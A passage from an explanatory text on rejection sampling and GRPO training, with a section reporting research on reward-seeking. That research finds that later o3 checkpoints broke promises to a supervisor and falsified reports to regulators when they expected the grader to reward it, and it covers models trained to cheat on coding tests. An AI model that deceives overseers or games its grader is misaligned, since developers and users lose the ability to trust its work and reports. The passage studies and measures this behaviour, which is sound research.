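For a new task, one round of rejection sampling is therefore a sensible first step. It tests the prompts and the checker before the developer builds anything more complicated, and its result is a baseline for GRPO. Reinforcement learning is worth the extra work when further rounds stop improving the model much but many prompts still have a mixture of correct and wrong completions. If the completions for almost every prompt are all correct or all wrong, GRPO will have little training signal, and the developer needs different prompts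 or partial credit.

### Running both in sequence

Large pipelines such as DeepSeek-R1's combine the two methods because each supplies something the other needs. At the start, GRPO needs prompts that the policy sometimes solves. At the quotation experiment's success rate of 0.48 per cent, 96 per cent of groups of eight responses contain no success. At a success rate of 14 per cent, only 30 per cent of groups contain none.

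Rejection sampling can help bridge this gap because it can draw many completions for one prompt in advance. At a success rate of 0.48 per cent, 500 draws have a 91 per cent chance of including at least one correct completion. SFT on these correct completions gives GRPO a better starting point. If none of the 500 is correct, the developer needs solutions from people or a stronger model.

Rejection sampling before reinforcement learning should preserve variety. The symbol arithmetic experiment shows how much GRPO benefits when the policy can already use several methods, and the RAFT++ results show how quickly training on successes can narrow a policy. Before reinforcement learning, a developer should keep a few distinct solutions per prompt rather than many copies of the most common one, and stop after one or two rounds of rejection sampling.

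After reinforcement learning, rejection sampling transfers the improved policy's abilities to a fresh or smaller model, as in the pipelines described earlier. It also transfers habits that the filters do not test for.

### Learning to please the grader

One such habit is **reward-seeking**, where a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, even when its users or developers want something else. A grader here is any automated process that scores the model. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to a model whose goal is to do the task whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

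In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compared the influence of a grader and a company's leadership on a model by changing what the model believed each preferred. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one coding style and the leadership prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies use the style they believe the grader prefers, the grader has more influence on the model than the leadership does.

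They applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during the run relative to that of the leadership, users and an invented European law. The relative influence of those three changed comparatively little. This is evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints absorb any document better, although the increase in the grader's influence was uncertain on some individual tests.

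Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the documents said the leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. So the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on whether it expected honesty to earn a reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

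The evidence for growth during training comes from one run of one model family, and the method needed a lot of adjustment before it gave reliable results. There is some support from two other models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with reinforcement learning to cheat on coding tests. In the simplest coding test, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

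Højmark and colleagues did not compare reinforcement learning with rejection sampling on the same prompts, so their results cannot show which produces more reward-seeking. Their nearest evidence comes from three models they built to check the study's method. They instructed gpt-oss-120b to serve the grader, users or the leadership, kept the completions that did so, rewrote the reasoning to hide the instruction and fine-tuned on the result. The model trained to serve the grader then followed the grader strongly. Filtering and SFT can therefore instil reward-seeking when the data contain it, but in this case the researchers added it deliberately.

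Ordinary rejection sampling plausibly creates the same pressure. Suppose 1 per cent of a policy's completions include reasoning about the grader, and these pass the checker 60 per cent of the time while the others pass 40 per cent of the time. If training copies the kept set exactly and the pass rates stay the same, such reasoning appears in 1.5 per cent of completions after one round, 3.3 per cent after three and 97 per cent after twenty. It has less time to spread in a few rounds of rejection sampling than in a long reinforcement learning run. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied reinforcement learning also makes reward-seeking more likely. The same could hold for rejection sampling on a wide range of prompts, since thinking about the grader can help on all of them.

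A developer can measure the difference by training two copies of a model on the same prompts and checker, one with each method, and applying the contrasting documents to both. This comparison matters most when the completions come from a model that has already gone through reinforcement learning. Searching the kept completions for mentions of a grader would miss some reward-seeking. On tests designed to reveal it, the o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of runs but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent.
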